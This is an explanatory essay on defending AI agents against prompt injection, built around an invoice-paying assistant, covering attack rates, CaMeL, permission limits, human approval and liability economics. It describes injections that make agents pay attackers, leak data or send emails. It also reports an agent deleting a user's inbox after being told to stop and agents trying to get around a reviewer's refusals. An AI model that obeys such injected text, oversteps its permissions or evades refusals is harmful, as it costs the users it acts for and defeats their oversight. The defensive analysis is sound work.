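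The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose attacks succeed 6% of the time in one scenario out of 30 and never in the rest. The average rate per attempt is 6% ÷ 30, or 0.2%. In 15 attempts, the attacker has a 60% chance of breaking the weak scenario and no chance of breaking the others, so the average is 60% ÷ 30, or 2.0%. Both figures match Opus 5's. Other distributions would fit too, but any uneven distribution gives a lower average after 15 attempts than a single shared rate would, because further attempts on an already broken scenario add nothing to the count.

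Opus 5's computer-use results in July were an extreme case, because all of Shade's successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of its 2,800 attempts overall, or about 15 times. With 200 attempts per scenario, its success rate in that one scenario was about 7.5%. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, Shade would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

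An average can therefore mislead about any particular application. Most deployments may be safer than the published rate implies, while a few are many times more exposed, and the contractor can't tell from the card which group its assistant falls into. To find out, it would have to run attacks on the assistant, using the firm's real tools and realistic invoices.

### From a rate to expected incidents

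The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. Suppose that the firm receives one doctored invoice a week and that each successful attack costs it $20,000. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the firm could expect about one fraudulent payment every ten years, for an average loss of about $2,100 a year. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, it could expect about 1.6 fraudulent payments and a loss of about $32,000 a year.

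If risk is concentrated as in the 30-scenario example, the expected loss is the same, but few firms' actual losses would be close to it. An assistant that resembled one of the 29 resistant scenarios would never make a fraudulent payment, while one that resembled the weak scenario would make about three a year if nobody intervened after the first.

A fraudster who sent one doctored invoice to each of 10,000 firms would, at a 0.2% success rate, receive an average of 20 payments, or $400,000. If all the firms used the same commercial assistant, a text that fooled one copy would probably fool many others, so the fraudster might get nothing from most texts and a very large sum from one. Anthropic makes a similar point about an email sent to a thousand inboxes.

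These are rough estimates. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked well on several models, so an ordinary fraudster's text might succeed less often than the benchmark rate. An attacker who had practised on the same assistant might succeed far more often. The calculation also assumes that nothing else stops the payment once the model follows the injection.

### Which safeguards reach the deployer

A contractor that buys access to a developer's model through an API gets the resistance trained into the model's weights, but not necessarily the rest of the system that the developer tested.

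| Safeguard | In the developer's own products | Through the API | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Yes | Yes | Yes, as released |
| Anthropic's injection probes | In many products, and always in Claude Cowork | Not listed as included | No |
| Auto mode | Default in Claude Code, available in products that use the Chrome connectors | Not listed as included | No |
| OpenAI's confirmation policy | On by default | Deployer writes its own | Deployer writes its own |
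| Auto-review | Built into OpenAI's Codex | Deployer builds its own | Deployer builds its own |
| OpenAI's monitoring of tool use | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic presents its probes and auto mode as features of its agentic products, including its coding tool Claude Code and its office assistant Claude Cowork. A contractor using the API should therefore plan around the "off" columns in the Claude table unless it adds equivalent safeguards. How much these safeguards help varies widely. On Fable 5.1, auto mode stopped all the browser attacks that had succeeded without it, and probes stopped more than three-quarters of those in the stronger coding test, but probes made no difference in computer use. On Sonnet 5, probes only lowered the stronger Shade's success rate in coding from 19.47% to 15.76%.

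Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both parts of auto mode because they act at different points. The browser results support this for the attacks tested, but those were fixed attacks that testers wrote against Opus 4.7, and an adaptive attack might do better. A contractor that copied the design would have to test its own version.

OpenAI's products have a similar mix. In its coding agent Codex, a second model called Auto-review judges certain commands that would run outside a set sandbox, and can block them. When OpenAI tested whether agents try to get around Auto-review's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra never did. A contractor could build a similar reviewer for payments, but it would need to check that its chosen model doesn't try to get around refusals more often than these models did.

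The monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, so it should include API customers. It checks for misaligned behaviour by the model, so it might detect an agent behaving strangely after an injection, but an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong supplier would be hard to recognise without access to the firm's records. API customers also get classifiers against misuse such as hacking, but these do not target injections.

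In other areas of safety, Anthropic explicitly encourages developers who use the API to write safeguards into their system prompts similar to those in its own products. In long conversations testing child safety, for example, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 100% of the time in Anthropic's chat application, which has one.

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model gets none of the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. It has to supply the filters, action checks and monitoring itself, or buy them from a cloud host or security vendor. The model may also be less resistant to prompt injection. In FrontierBreach, attacks on the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded about half the time, five times as often as attacks on Claude Fable 5.2. The developer cannot patch a copy running on somebody else's computers,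 so the deployer must install each new version and repeat its tests.

A deployer that downloads the weights gains some advantages for defence. It can add its own training, such as RAISED, and no classifier will silently pass its requests to an older model. It can also keep a tested version indefinitely, whereas a developer may retire a model that an API customer depends on. A small firm with one contractor is unlikely to have the staff or computing power to use these advantages well.

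## Limits that hold even when the model is fooled

An injection that gets past the model's training and the deployer's prompts still has to act through the application's tools. Whoever builds the application decides what those tools can do, and limits on the tools, unlike rules in the system prompt, don't depend on the model obeying them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. The agent could not have deleted the messages if its mail tool had lacked a delete function.

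### Limits on the invoice assistant

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, suggests working out the most serious outcome an agent can bring about without another, independent decision. An invoice assistant with full access to the firm's bank account could empty the account. Six limits would reduce the damage it could do.

| Limit | Setting for the invoice assistant | Harm it removes | Harm it leaves |
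|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Payments only to accounts in a supplier file that the assistant cannot edit | Payment to the attacker's account | Inflated, duplicate or early payments to real suppliers |
| Separate accounts | Its own mailbox for invoices, and a bank account that the firm tops up weekly | Leaks of the owner's other mail, loss of the main balance | Leaks of invoices, loss of the week's money |
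| Sandbox | Attachments open in a closed environment without the firm's files or passwords | Theft or destruction of other files | Misuse of the email and payment tools, which must still work |
| Blocked outbound addresses | Connections only to the bank and mail server, email only to suppliers on file | Data sent to the attacker's server or address | Data hidden in an allowed email or a payment reference |
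| Spending cap | $2,000 a payment and $10,000 a week without approval | Large losses | Small losses, repeated up to the weekly cap |
| Human approval | A person confirms each new payee | Bad payments that the person notices | Bad payments that the person approves |

Limiting payments to accounts in the supplier file probably gives the most protection for the least effort. Prompts and training are weak defenses against a forged notice of new bank details, but with this limit the notice could not redirect a payment unless a person entered the new details in the file. The fraudster would have to fool that person, as in ordinary invoice fraud.

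A spending cap doesn't make a successful attack any less likely, but it limits the loss. In the earlier example with GPT-5.6 Sol, the firm lost about $32,000 a year, at $20,000 per successful attack. With a cap of $2,000 per payment, the loss falls to about $3,200 a year if each successful attack yields a single payment. An attacker could also use one injection to request several payments, which is why the weekly cap of $10,000 matters. If every successful attack reached that cap, the firm would lose about $16,000 a year.

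Separate accounts also help after an attack. OpenAI's guide recommends giving an agent an identity distinct from any employee's, with short-lived credentials for one task and one resource. The firm can then cut off the assistant without locking out staff, and its logs show which payments the assistant made. Sandboxing is safe but high-maintenance, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs configuring.

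An action can fall within permissions like these without being part of the task. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tries to renew the company's document-signing subscription, which is about to lapse, so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user forbade. The invoice assistant may be allowed to read one supplier's prices and to email another supplier, but the firm would not want it to email the first supplier's prices to the second. To prevent that, the software has to track where each piece of data came from.

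### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks data in this way. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text without being able to act. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which would handle an invoice as follows:

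1. The privileged model receives only the firm's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the invoice, extract the supplier and amount, look up the supplier's account, pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it as a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the requested fields.
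4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others carries their tags too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

The hidden line in the invoice can reach only the quarantined model. It cannot add a payment or an email to the plan, because the plan already exists. It can still corrupt a field, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. To prevent this, the contractor could use the policies in step 5 to require that the account number come from the supplier file. The invoice could then still influence which supplier gets paid, but not which account number is used for that supplier.

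Writing these policies is difficult. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples forbids a payment whenever untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means that the rule must hold at every point on every path through the plan. The rule is sensible for a personal assistant that pays amounts its user has typed in, but it would block every payment by the invoice assistant, because the amount always comes from the invoice. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks such rules before the plan runs and has the privileged model repair a plan that fails. This avoids wasted work, but a repair cannot help when the task itself breaks the rule.

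### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. In a full rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59, though such a design may let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's designers ran the test with an adapted version of CaMeL, so the results may understate what CaMeL can do.

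Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the loss in task completion due to the fixed plan from the loss due to the policies. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 harmless runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 and 18. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attack runs without policies and in none of 588 with them.

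On this benchmark, separating the plan from the data provided nearly all of the protection, and the policies halved output to stop the last 1% of attacks. One reason is that in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never call. AgentDojo's attacks are also static, and the policies would probably matter more against an attacker who concentrated on corrupting fields.

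Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, RANDORI, whose plan can "endorse" particular untrusted values, accepting them for a sensitive action. The agent chooses which values to endorse before it reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 harmless runs, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong.

Both failures came from the same case, which is very close to the firm's. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. The user had asked for every step, and the data was in the right format. If the plan cannot endorse the file's contents, the attack fails, but so does every genuine request to pay as a file instructs. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and excluded it from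 the attacks they try to stop. Tracking where data came from cannot establish whether it is true, so the firm needs an independent record, such as the supplier file or a purchase order.

CaMeL's tracking has gaps too. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", then changes it only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as secret even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this by studying the interpreter. They wrote RANDORI in a language that rules out such leaks, and they have machine-checked proofs of this.

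### Open-ended tasks

A fixed plan suits AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require such changes. They average about seven steps, and the agent must follow a helpful instruction from a third party to finish each one. The table shows the paper's results for four systems that restrict an agent from outside the model. Tool Filter starts by removing tools that look unnecessary, Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works, and DRIFT makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it.

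| System | GPT-4o: harmless tasks completed (%) | GPT-4o: attack success (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmless tasks completed (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, so its perfect security score is meaningless here. The invoice assistant would also fail to finish a task whenever the bank connector's reply required a step that the privileged model had not planned.

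The test was harsher than a real deployment in one respect, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. A real assistant could stop and ask the firm for a new request. CaMeL also needs policies for each setting, so *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of its own AgentDyn test. The attacks were weak and static, so their low success rates against the other systems are weak evidence of how those systems would hold up against a determined attacker.

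Stronger models lose less performance under these limits when tasks can be planned ahead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark in which a lead agent hands professional tasks to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

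They also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. In one experiment, three CaMeL agents had to summarise job applicants' details from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database told them to email the details to an outside address. The lead agent never read it as an instruction, but pasted the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

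Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5's rate was 0.0% even without protection, so these attacks are too weak to show what the design adds to the best models.

Agents that click through a graphical interface are harder to protect in this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a long program with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, but 28.4% with only one attempt.

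An attacker can also steer such an agent down a branch its plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices. Policies on data are hard to apply here because a click at a screen position, unlike "send money", has no fixed meaning. This is another reason to connect the invoice assistant to the bank through a dedicated tool.

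### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a contractor can apply without building an interpreter. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

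The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but its third property is broader, covering payments as well as leaks. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously and needs at least human approval or another reliable form of validation.

The invoice assistant needs all three, because it reads outsiders' documents, uses the firm's bank account and pays people. The contractor could try to remove each in turn:

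- To remove A, it could accept invoices only from known senders. New suppliers could then not send bills, and an attacker who broke into a known supplier's mailbox would still get through.
- To remove B, it could keep the assistant away from the bank and the firm's records, which would leave it unable to pay.
- To remove C, it could have the assistant prepare payments for a person to release. The firm would keep the saving in data entry but lose the automatic payment it wanted.

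The contractor could also split the work into two sessions. The first would read the invoice and return only a supplier number, an amount and a date, and the second would pay without seeing the invoice. A number cannot contain an instruction, but it can be false, so the second session would still need the supplier file and the spending cap. If the first session passed on a free-text summary instead, the arrangement would fail as Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents did.

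For a product like this, the rule mostly establishes that supervision is needed, and the contractor has to make it work. Meta concedes that some popular uses will fit the rule badly, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also notes that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Approval moves the task to the end user

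An application that asks for approval relies on the end user to recognise the attack. People do this badly when the requests are frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they look harder at less routine requests.

Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to use the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

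People did better in Yan's study, which had 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 81% of the rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when asked, and blocked only about 40% overall. The study involved no attacker, and some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

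The higher blocking rate may be due to the short session and to plain descriptions that named the data, recipient or amount. Poor descriptions seem to matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the effect clear.

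If the firm's owner caught bad payments at the rate of Anthropic's testers, the expected loss of $32,000 a year would fall only to about $28,000. At the rate in Yan's first group, it would fall to about $13,000. Neither study involved payments, so these figures only illustrate how much the loss depends on the owner's attention. The contractor can help the owner catch more bad payments by asking only about new payees and changed accounts, and by showing the account on file next to the one on the invoice. If the prompt only repeats the details the assistant extracted from a forged invoice, the owner has nothing to check them against.

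In December 2025, OpenAI advised users of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows, or to limit which sites it can log in to. It also advised them to check confirmation requests carefully and to give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to review their email and "take whatever action is needed".

The first is least privilege applied by the user. It works whether or not the user spots an attack, but it cannot help with a task that requires a login, such as paying from the firm's bank account. The third offers less protection than it seems to. In OpenAI's demonstration of an attack it had since trained against, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

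### Where the developer controls these limits too

With Atlas, OpenAI trains the model, builds the browser and decides when the agent must ask for confirmation, so it can change any of these in response to a new attack. OpenAI says its automated attacker has exposed weaknesses in monitoring and other safeguards as well as in the model. The user controls only which accounts the agent is logged in to, how the request is worded and how to answer each confirmation request.

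Anthropic has similar control over Claude Code. In August 2026 it made auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with Anthropic's own classifier, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though users can switch back. Auto mode remained opt-in at first for customers using the API or a cloud host.

The connection between agent and tools is another place to set limits. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic originally developed, and software placed between the agent and a tool can block a call before it runs. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the Rule of Two's properties they involve. Yan points out that no central authority currently checks whether tool descriptions are accurate. Yan's classifier, which sorted tools by their descriptions, missed 14% of the tools that a user's "never" rule should have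 blocked.

When a provider runs the agent, OpenAI's guide divides the work much as CoSAI does. The provider must also protect any credentials it stores, while the customer still decides how much authority the agent has and when it needs approval. So even if the firm bought a finished assistant from a model developer, it would have to set the spending cap and maintain the supplier file itself, and the product would need settings for both.

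## Arguments over who should carry the burden

The contractor can cap what the invoice assistant spends, and the developer can retrain the model, but neither can do the other's job. This leaves open how much each should do and which has fallen short when a doctored invoice gets through. Some people put the main burden on deployers, some put it on developers, and others want to divide it according to what each party controls and knows.

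### Deployers first

AWS takes this position in its Bedrock documentation. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prompt injection is a weakness in applications, as SQL injection is.
2. With SQL injection, the supplier provides a secure database engine and the customer who writes the application prevents the attack.
3. A model-hosting service is a secure engine in the same sense.
4. So the customer has to prevent prompt injection.

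AWS follows the analogy closely in its recommended remedies, telling customers to validate input, remove or escape special characters, use parameterised queries, avoid joining strings together, and run penetration tests.

The main objection, which David C makes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A database engine supplies that protection, and the customer only has to use it. The contractor has nothing similar and has to join strings, and escaping special characters does little against an instruction in plain English. David C also warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. Parameterised queries are still good advice for any database the assistant writes to, but they don't stop the model from following instructions in the invoice. The claim that the host supplies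 a secure engine therefore fails, because the weakness is in the engine.

A defender of the AWS position can reply that this argument also counts against relying on developers, because if models are inherently confusable, training won't fix that. David C addresses most of his advice to the people who design applications. He says they should put deterministic limits on what the system can do, and should not use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a supplier can't make payments from the firm's account, so an assistant reading a supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to either.

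The reply supports only part of the conclusion, that deployers have to limit the damage. Developers may still be able to reduce a risk that nobody can eliminate. OpenAI cut the success rate of its own test attacks about 18-fold between two models, which no customer could have done. The SQL precedent is also less favourable to AWS than it looks. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches had led to better methods and better defaults, which usually come from whoever supplies the tools.

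A better argument for putting deployers first is that developers lack the knowledge needed to judge some requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really did approve it, which the email can't establish. The paper argues informally that no fixed policy solves this, because a model that rejects such claims will block genuine approvals and one that accepts them will let forged ones through. A developer training one model for a very large number of customers can't know who approved what at each of them.

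Deployers may also lack relevant knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best how they will use a system, but may not know about failure modes that somebody further up the supply chain has already identified. Still, the deployer, unlike the developer, can connect the assistant to the firm's approval records. This seems decisive for refunds and invoices, but it helps much less with a browser agent that reads strangers' web pages, because nobody keeps records to check those pages against.

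### Developers first

The opposite case starts from who can act at scale:

1. Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model.
2. One round of training protects every customer.
3. Many deployers are small and have no security staff.
4. The party that can protect the most people at the least cost should carry the burden.
5. So the developer should carry it.

Many experts seem to assign model developers much of the responsibility for addressing AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. On a five-point scale of responsibility, developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies such as regulators received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. Users received at most a moderate rating, although the experts judged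 them among the most vulnerable. One participant compared developers to social media platforms and called them "the best point of intervention".

The survey is only weak evidence about prompt injection because it covered AI risks in general, from discrimination to weapons. Its definition of responsibility also combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so the experts may have given developers a high score because they thought developers should do the work, or only because they thought developers contribute to the harm.

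*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research finding that developers tend to be able to avoid harm at the least cost, and that operators can do less as models become more autonomous or as the developer's informational advantage grows. The paper is about catastrophes, where a spending cap doesn't help. A firm that deploys an invoice assistant can still decide which accounts the assistant may pay, even though more autonomy makes each step harder to supervise.

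Scale also helps attackers, because a developer's mistakes reach every customer, just as its improvements do. One reply is that the developer can also repair every hosted copy at once, and may notice an attack spreading across customers when each customer sees only one odd payment. This is a good reply for closed models, provided that somebody notices the attack.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that training changes how often attacks succeed but not how much damage a successful one can do. The developer doesn't know whether an assistant can spend $50 or $5 million, and it doesn't control how many invoices the firm lets the assistant handle without review. It could train the model to ask for confirmation before every payment, but that would annoy most customers, and people who see too many requests stop reading them.

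The claim that small deployers lack skill is true of filters and adaptive testing but mostly false of the measures that matter most to the firm. Keeping a list of approved suppliers takes no knowledge of machine learning. However, the firm may not know that it needs such a list, especially if it has read that its model resists more than 99% of injections.

### Dividing the work by control and knowledge

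The remaining position gives each party its own part:

1. Each party controls layers that the others can't change.
2. Each party knows things that the others don't.
3. Nobody should answer for what it can neither control nor know.
4. So each party should secure its own layer and pass on what it knows.

Frontier Model Forum says that guidance should address each actor and the layers under its direct control. Developers should anticipate how customers will use their models and keep working on resistance to injection. Deployers should apply established controls such as sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring. The shops and websites that an agent visits also have a role, because they may be able to detect the limits of its authority. Each party's position suits its own interests, since a cloud host assigns prevention to its customers, while the Forum, an industry body of model developers, thinks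 that everyone should help.

The premise about knowledge is well supported. An attacker usually has to try several versions before one works, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. The contractor would see in its logs that the assistant had tried three times to pay an account that isn't in the supplier file. The developer may be able to see similar text arriving at many customers, but neither party can see the whole pattern unless they share what they find.

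Critics of shared responsibility say it lets everyone rely on everyone else. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, used a formal model to show that adding redundant safeguards operated by people can make a system less reliable, because each person counts on the others. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component prevents two companies from each assuming that the other is checking the invoices, but a company can still do its own job cheaply in the hope that another layer will catch its mistakes.

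Dividing the work by control also doesn't settle how much work each party should do. The contractor controls whether the assistant has a filter, but a firm with $500 at risk can't decide from that whether to buy one. It has to compare what a precaution costs with what it saves.

### Cheapest cost avoider and two-party care

Economists and lawyers have studied this comparison for decades in connection with road accidents, pollution and defective products. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law, apart from doing justice, should minimise the total cost of accidents. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), he included accident losses, precautions by both sides, insurance and administration. One shortcut is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability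 in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) also draws on this idea and proposes a test for when a party should pay without proof of fault.

Developers and deployers can both invoke the rule that whoever can prevent harm more cheaply should carry the burden, since training is very cheap per customer and a supplier file is also very cheap. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that this rule assumes either party could prevent the accident completely by itself, in which case only the one with the lower cost should act. Neither can fully prevent harm from prompt injection, since some attacks still work after training and a spending cap still allows small losses.

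Shavell's model of two-party care fits better. Let *x* be what one party spends on precautions, *y* what the other spends, *p*(*x*, *y*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it does. The aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x, y)h

In general, both the developer and the deployer should spend money on precautions. Each should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar, given what the other is doing. How much the deployer should spend therefore depends on how well the developer has trained the model to resist prompt injection.

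In Shavell's analysis, victims who receive full compensation have no reason to take care. If the developer repaid every fraudulent payment, the firm would gain nothing by maintaining its supplier file. Rules that make a party's liability or compensation depend on whether it took proper care can in principle give both parties the right incentives. But a court applying them has to know what proper care was, which generally requires knowing how *p* depends on *x* and *y*.

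### A worked example

Suppose 5,000 deployers use one model, and each expects to lose $20,000 a year to prompt injection. The developer can spend $10 million a year on training that cuts these losses by 90%. Each deployer can also buy a filter for $5,000 a year that halves whatever loss remains. The numbers are invented, and the table gives totals for all 5,000 deployers in millions of dollars a year.

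| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Filters only | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Training only | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Training and filters | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Without training, a filter is worth buying because it saves each deployer $10,000 and costs $5,000. After training, the typical deployer's expected loss is $2,000 and the filter saves only $1,000. Even a perfect filter wouldn't be worth $5,000 then. Requiring everyone to have both layers would double the total cost compared with training alone.

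Suppose a larger deployer, perhaps a payroll company, began with an expected loss of $2 million. Training reduces that to $200,000, and the filter then saves $100,000 for the same $5,000. The filter saves more than it costs for any deployer whose original expected loss was above $10,000 if the model is untrained, or above $100,000 if it is trained. A uniform duty on deployers would therefore make little sense in this example, because what a deployer should add depends on how much it has at stake.

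The result applies to precautions that do the same job as training at a higher price, but some of the contractor's work is much cheaper. A spending cap that cost $200 a year to administer and halved the losses remaining after training would save the typical deployer $1,000. Other work determines how effective the training is. Suppose training cuts losses by 90% if the scaffolding labels the invoice as untrusted data, but by only 50% if it doesn't. Correct labelling is worth $8,000 a year to each deployer, and the developer cannot replace it by spending more.

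### Free riding

Developers and deployers won't necessarily arrive at the cheapest arrangement on their own. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models systems whose reliability depends on several parties, each of which chooses its effort selfishly. It separates three cases, in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the weakest effort, or on the best one.

Where efforts add up, the party with the most to gain per dollar of its own cost does all the work and the others free ride. Total effort is always too low. If the party that cares most isn't the one that can do the work most cheaply, the wrong party may also end up doing it. In the worked example, the training costs $2,000 per customer and a much less effective filter costs $5,000. But if the developer loses nothing when an invoice is paid to a fraudster, and can't charge more for a safer model,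 it has no reason to train. Each deployer will then buy a filter, and the total cost will be $75 million instead of $20 million.

The order in which the parties act can make this worse, or at least no better. A developer decides how much to train its model against prompt injection before its customers choose their safeguards. In Varian's model, a party that moves first and has less to gain per dollar will do nothing, because it knows the other will act.

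Varian proposes charging the party that can reduce failures most cheaply for everyone else's losses. He adds that this version of the cheapest-cost-avoider rule is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as when reliability depends on the parties' total effort. If reliability depends on the weakest effort, every party has to meet a standard of care, and making one party pay for everything won't achieve that.

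### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that the training and the filter fail independently, so the filter halves whatever gets past the training. Against an adaptive attacker, they may fail together. Suppose that half of each deployer's $20,000 loss comes from fixed attacks and half from adaptive attacks that beat both defences. Training reduces the loss from fixed attacks to $1,000 but leaves the $10,000 loss from adaptive attacks unchanged. A deployer that trusts the filter's advertised 50% would expect to save $5,500, slightly more than the filter costs, but would save only $500. A spending cap that halved the loss from every successful attack would save the full $5,500, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

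Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found something like this joint failure in an experiment with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, and one of them falsely claimed that the user's assistant had authority to reply. Two of Meta's filters could hardly tell the emails apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim, and the version trained with Meta-SecAlign's method replied to 88.2%. Neither the filters nor the models made up for the other's weakness. The filters were at a disadvantage because they saw the email but not the user's request, though deployers commonly use them this way.

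Training is less sensitive to this problem than the filter is, at least with these numbers. Training costs a tenth of the total expected loss, so it is worth buying if it prevents more than 10% of losses, even if it was advertised as preventing 90%. The typical deployer's filter has no comparable margin.

Deployers also can't tell from a system card how well a model resists attacks on their own application. Suppose the contractor doesn't know whether training has reduced the firm's expected loss to $2,000 or left it at $20,000. Buying the filter loses $4,000 in the first case and gains $5,000 in the second, so it is worth buying only if the chance that the training has failed is above about 44%. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the chance is that high for a particular assistant.

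This ignorance affects the developer's behaviour too. Shavell analysed firms whose customers know the average risk of a type of product but not the risk of each firm's version. Without liability, a firm that spends more on safety can't charge more for its product, so no firm spends anything on safety. If customers underestimate the average risk, they also buy too much of the product. Published tests by outsiders should help, because they let a developer show that it has been careful.

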